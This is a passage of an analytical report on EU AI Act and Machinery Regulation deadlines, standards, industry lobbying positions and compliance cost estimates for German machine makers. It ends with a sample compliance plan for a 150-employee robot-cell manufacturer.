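VDMA calls HAS assessments a critical bottleneck and says that about 13 consultants deal with roughly 800 machinery standards. Yet it also complains that the AI Act is exempt from these assessments and asks for one approach to all product laws. If the Commission extended the present system to AI, the AI standards would probably take even longer. VDMA wants the system reformed first, with consultants involved during drafting and allowed to talk to the committees, so that experts don't finish a standard only to learn that it fails the assessment.

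### Requests for more time

ZVEI, the electrical industry association, asked for more time instead. In its *Nationale Umsetzung der KI-Verordnung* of 10 October 2025, it called 24 months from the availability of the harmonised standards realistic. It also warned of a shortage of notified bodies, as there had been for medical devices. Under VDMA's forecast, ZVEI's 24 months would mean that the duties start between July and December 2029, eleven to sixteen months later than under the AI Omnibus.

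Tying the deadline to the standards would guarantee companies enough time to prepare. But nobody would know the date in advance, and any delay by the experts writing the standards, many of whom come from the affected industry, would also delay when the law applies. Lawmakers chose fixed dates, so companies now bear the risk that the standards are late again.

Several industry associations made a similar request about the Machinery Regulation in September 2025. There is no firm evidence that VDMA signed it, so it can't count as VDMA's position. In *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), the associations asked the Commission to suspend the compulsory outside check of self-evolving safety systems until at least 24 months after the Commission had settled the meaning of the term in its guide to the regulation. They argued that engineers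 choose a machine's safety architecture early, so a later change of interpretation could disrupt the whole design.

ETUC opposed any postponement and replied that notified bodies don't need harmonised standards to obtain accreditation for AI in machines. Accreditors can review whether a body's procedure matches the technical state of the art and whether its staff are competent. They can also have the body demonstrate its methods on test models, and the body can gather information from manufacturers. ETUC added that the guide was already late and that nobody could say when it would be ready, so the check might not start for years.

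ETUC is right that an outside check is possible without the standards, and right about the open-ended date. Its claim that the regulation is clear is less convincing, because two notified bodies could reasonably disagree about whether a frozen neural network is "self-evolving". Accreditation also doesn't ensure that there are enough notified bodies.

The associations later dropped the AI demand, and their *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* asks only for more time on cybersecurity. The AI Omnibus did not postpone the third-party check, which still becomes compulsory on 20 January 2027.

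### Which standards a machine maker can use

From that date until the delegated act applies, a machine maker can use the ordinary machinery standards for guards, emergency stops and control systems, but must justify the AI part case by case. It can follow EN 18286 voluntarily, and a notified body may find that helpful. However, the standard gives no presumption of conformity with the Machinery Regulation, because the requirements it would cover are not yet in Annex III.

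Once the delegated act has added the AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, the regulation's new Article 20(10) lets manufacturers use the AI Act's standards to show conformity until machinery has its own. They can use only the standards the Commission has cited, which at present cover only quality management.

Companies may need this bridge for a long time. Suppose the Commission finishes the delegated act in March 2028 and only then starts on a request for machinery standards. If the request takes the average 1.2 years and the drafting takes 52 weeks, the standards would arrive in mid-2030, assuming no delays. VDMA's idea of preliminary requests would help, since the Commission could begin while it is still writing the act. Lawmakers have also told the Commission to request standards that serve both the AI Act and the product laws. But these should build on AI Act standards that the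 Commission has already cited, so they can hardly arrive before those.

The maker of a hand-loaded press with high-risk AI can do its own conformity assessment only if it has standards for all the relevant requirements, which from August 2028 should include those on AI. Article 20(10) lets AI Act standards support a presumption of conformity but doesn't mention self-assessment, though it would be reasonable to accept them for both purposes. Article 43 of the AI Act explicitly guarantees that high-risk AI doesn't affect the choice of procedure, but only for Section A products. VDMA supported that clause, but the clause doesn't cover its members' machines because VDMA also got machinery moved to Section B.

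## Planning cost and time in a small or mid-sized company

A small machine maker has to set a budget and timetable before it can read most of the standards or the delegated act. VDMA offers its members guidance on the law, but some of it predates the AI Omnibus, and reliable cost figures are hard to find.

### VDMA's guidance and its age

VDMA wrote an FAQ on the AI Act with the law firm FPS. VDMA's web page *Artificial Intelligence*, which collects its articles on the subject, lists the second edition among the news of early 2025. VDMA calls the FAQ "non-binding guidance". It predates the Commission's proposal for the AI Omnibus, so a company should check the dates it gives, and anything it contains about machinery, against the amended law. It is unclear whether non-members can get the FAQ.

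The factsheets belong to VDMA's regulatory cockpit, an online overview of laws that affect machine makers. *Das VDMA-Regulierungscockpit* (Baake, 2025) describes how a company can filter the laws by its number of employees, revenue and balance-sheet total, then look up whether a law affects it, from when, and what to do. The cockpit covers current laws and those due within five years. Baake promised continual updates, so the AI Act factsheet should be safer to use than the FAQ, provided VDMA has revised it since July 2026. Only VDMA members can use the cockpit and the factsheets.

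In September 2025, Gorenflos López announced a checklist for companies that use AI, which VDMA was still working on. There is no clear sign that it has been published since. VDMA's checklist for generative AI, also for members only, is a separate document that helps companies get started with such tools.

The digitaLegis working group works on where digitisation and law overlap, according to VDMA's *Digitalization & Industrie 4.0*. It could be a good place to ask how other companies interpret a term like "self-evolving", though VDMA doesn't make clear who may join. For AI in personnel work, VDMA referred members to a paper by BDA, the confederation of German employers' associations. BDA (2026) has since published a guide, dated August. Because the guide came out after the AI Omnibus, it is a better starting point for a personnel department than the 2025 material.

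The dates that VDMA gave members in 2025 show how much has changed:

| Rules | VDMA's date in 2025 | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | In force |
| General-purpose AI models and penalties | 2 August 2025 | In force |
| Most other rules, including transparency | 2 August 2026 | Largely in force |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
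| High-risk AI in products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028, for machinery through the delegated act |

A company that works to the old deadlines will prepare its recruitment software 16 months early, which wastes some money but breaks no law. Overlooking the Machinery Regulation after hearing that "the AI rules" have moved to 2028 would be a worse mistake.

### What providers and deployers must do

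Gorenflos López explained that the AI Act's "provider" usually corresponds to the manufacturer in machinery law. He listed these duties for providers of high-risk AI:

| Group | Duties |
|---|---|
| The AI system | Risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| The company | Quality management, storage of documents and logs, corrective action, cooperation with authorities |
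| Market access | Conformity assessment, partly by an outside body, declaration of conformity, registration, accessibility |

For machinery, the list is now only a preview of the delegated act, though it still applies directly to providers of recruitment software.

Quality management takes the most work in a company that has to build a quality management system from scratch. Many machine makers already have one, and will probably find it harder to record where the AI's training data came from and prove that the AI works. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed a manufacturing company that could document its development process but didn't know which methods of validating the AI's performance would be accepted. They also found that manufacturers expected the AI standards to fit closely with ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, but struggled to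 document AI decisions on fast production lines.

A deployer has less to do. According to Gorenflos López, it must:

- follow the instructions for use
- assign competent, trained people to oversee the system
- use suitable and representative input data
- monitor the system and report risks and incidents immediately
- keep logs for at least six months
- inform employees before using the system at work
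- use the system only if it is in the EU database
- carry out a data protection impact assessment where necessary
- cooperate with the authorities

Oversight is likely to take the most time, because someone has to understand the software well enough to overrule it. The database item is too broad for a private company, since Article 26(8) of the AI Act imposes that duty on public bodies. The list also omits a company's duty under Article 26(11) to tell job applicants that it uses high-risk AI to make or support decisions about them.

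### Where the €600,000 comes from

On 7 May 2026, DIGITALEUROPE said the deal to move machinery to Section B would spare a typical small or mid-sized company up to €600,000 in duplicate compliance costs in the first year, citing Kilian and colleagues.

Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 organisations with 5 to 4,000 employees, including the AI developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. The organisations worked in machinery and manufacturing, finance, publishing, education and many other fields. Kilian is on the board of the German AI Association and runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems, where Ebel also works. They have a professional interest in the subject, though their numbers come from the organisations they interviewed.

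Their discussion of costs does not give a total of €600,000. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* gives the same maximum for a company with 50 workers and breaks it down into €300,000 for operations, €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for personnel. DIGITALEUROPE probably added the same three amounts.

The three amounts come from different kinds of company. AI providers expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, which Kilian and colleagues considered a heavy burden for a startup with fewer than 20 employees. One medical technology company estimated that certification would cost more than €200,000. Legal technology companies reported annual costs of €200,000 to €300,000, which may already include staff costs. The total therefore doesn't represent any company in the sample and may count some costs twice. Kilian and colleagues also mention a manufacturer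 that devotes significant staff time to the AI Act, but give no amount in euros.

DIGITALEUROPE's word "duplicative" is also a problem, because only part of the AI Act costs that the interviewees estimated overlaps with other product law. The move to Section B does not eliminate these costs, since the notified body's check remains and the delegated act is still to come.

### The Commission's lower figures

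*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system. The estimate applies to high-risk systems that already come under product-safety and quality-management rules, which seems close to a machine maker's situation. But the Commission document behind the range is hard to identify, so the figure is second-hand.

According to DataGuidance, a legal information service, an older study for the Commission put the cost of compliance at about €30,000 a year for an average AI product, or roughly 17% of the investment in it. The estimate covers training data, record-keeping, information, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

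The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal for the AI Omnibus, contains a narrower figure from the original impact assessment: about €8,000 per high-risk system for documentation and the provision of information. The Commission also estimated that compliance and verification would cost 34% more without harmonised standards. It based this on a survey in which 20% of respondents expected an increase of more than 80%, 13.33% expected 50–80%, 26.67% expected 20–50%, and the rest gave no figure. Using 80% for the top group, the midpoints for the next two, and zero for those who gave no figure yields exactly 34%. Leaving out the last group raises the average to about 57%, so the Commission's estimate is probably too low.

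### Why the estimates are so far apart

Much of the gap comes from quality management systems, which cost hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, included this cost in his 2021 estimate, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). Commission staff left it out because most companies that make AI already have such a system, and said that including it would be "misleading".

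Mueller's think tank estimated that one high-risk product could cost a business with at most 50 employees up to €400,000. An EU official told Tech Monitor that the figure came from the medical device sector and was an expert's maximum for a company of 100 employees that had to create a quality management system from scratch. A company without a quality system would have to pay for one, but it makes little sense to count the full cost for a machine maker that has had one for years.

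The same think tank projected that AI investment would fall by almost 20%, and DIGITALEUROPE repeated this projection in its May statement. CEPS (2021), a research institute that worked on the study behind the 17% figure, objected that the think tank seemed to have applied that 17% to all AI investment. The study assumed that only 10% of AI systems would bear the cost.

| Source | Amount | What it covers |
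|---|---|---|
| DIGITALEUROPE | Up to €600,000 in the first year | A company's staff, certification and operations, apparently added up from different industries |
| Tech Monitor | Up to €400,000 | A company's new quality management system, based on medical devices |
| Mills | €23,850 to €40,400 | One system, with product-safety and quality rules already in place |
| DataGuidance | About €30,000 a year | One average AI product |
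| European Commission | About €8,000 | Documentation and information for one system |

None of these figures is specific to machine makers. VDMA doesn't appear to have published a cost estimate or a survey of its members' costs, although it would be well placed to run one. It has, however, publicised a study estimating that generative AI could add €28 billion to the industry's profits.

For a first budget, a machine maker with a working quality system could start from Mills's range and add the Commission's 34% for missing standards. That gives about €32,000 to €54,000 per system. Using the 57% surcharge instead gives about €37,000 to €63,000. The company should ask a notified body for a separate quote, because it is unclear whether the range includes the body's fee. A company without a quality system should expect to pay several times as much.

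### A plan for a company with 150 employees

Suppose a company with 150 employees and €30 million in annual sales builds robot cells that stack boxes on pallets. A camera with a neural network stops the robot when somebody steps into the cell, and the network keeps learning at the customer's site. The system therefore falls under Part A and counts as high-risk. The company also buys software that ranks job applicants.

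The company should now, in December 2026, list every AI system it sells or uses and record how it classified each one. It must already obey the bans, so its personnel department can't use a video-interview tool that reads applicants' emotions. Penalties have applied since August 2025. Mills gives the maximum for prohibited practices as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but for small and mid-sized companies the AI Act uses the lower of the two, which is €2.1 million for this company.

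The company should also keep training the staff who work with AI. The original Act required this from February 2025. The Commission proposed replacing that requirement with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage training, so the company should check the amended Article 4 before changing its training. The Commission put the average extra cost at no more than €1,000 per company, so stopping would save little.

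The company can prepare the full AI Act documentation for the camera later. But it should start recording where the training images came from, which version of the network it tested and how often the network missed a person, because these details are very difficult to reconstruct two years later.

On **20 January 2027**, the Machinery Regulation begins to apply, and there is no sign of a general postponement. From then on, the company can't put another cell with the learning camera on the market until a notified body has assessed the safety system. Cells it already placed on the market under the Machinery Directive can stay on the market.

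About six weeks remain, so if the company hasn't yet approached a notified body, it is unlikely to have a certificate in time. It could instead sell the cells with a conventional light curtain, which stops the robot when somebody breaks a beam, and add the camera after the assessment. Freezing the network might also avoid the outside check, but that reading is disputed, and relying on it would put the January deliveries at risk.

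The AI Act's duties for recruitment software begin on **2 December 2027**. The software's supplier is the provider and has to do most of the work. By that summer, the company should ask the supplier for written confirmation that the software will comply, and add this to the contract at renewal. The company then needs to choose and train the people who will oversee the rankings, arrange to keep the logs, and prepare notices for employees and applicants. Data protection law already applies, so any impact assessment it requires can't wait until December.

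The company can easily become a provider by accident. If its personnel department uses a general chatbot to rank CVs, the company may turn the chatbot into a high-risk system under Article 25 and so take on the provider's duties. Kilian and colleagues describe this shift for general-purpose models in high-risk settings. For a company of this size, an internal ban on ranking applicants with general chatbots is much cheaper than compliance.

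The new AI requirements for machinery must apply by 2 August 2028. Even if the Commission finishes the delegated act by the end of March, the company will have only about four months to study it and adapt. Most companies that Kilian and colleagues interviewed estimated that a single technical standard typically takes 12 months to implement, even with outside help.

The company should therefore begin in the summer of 2027, using the AI Act's technical requirements as a draft. It can compare them with the file it prepared for the notified body and close the obvious gaps in risk management, logging and data records. It can wait for the delegated act before buying new compliance software or rewriting its quality manual. The Commission proposed in the AI Omnibus to extend simplified quality management from the smallest companies to all small and mid-sized ones. This company would benefit only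 if the delegated act gives machine makers the same relief.
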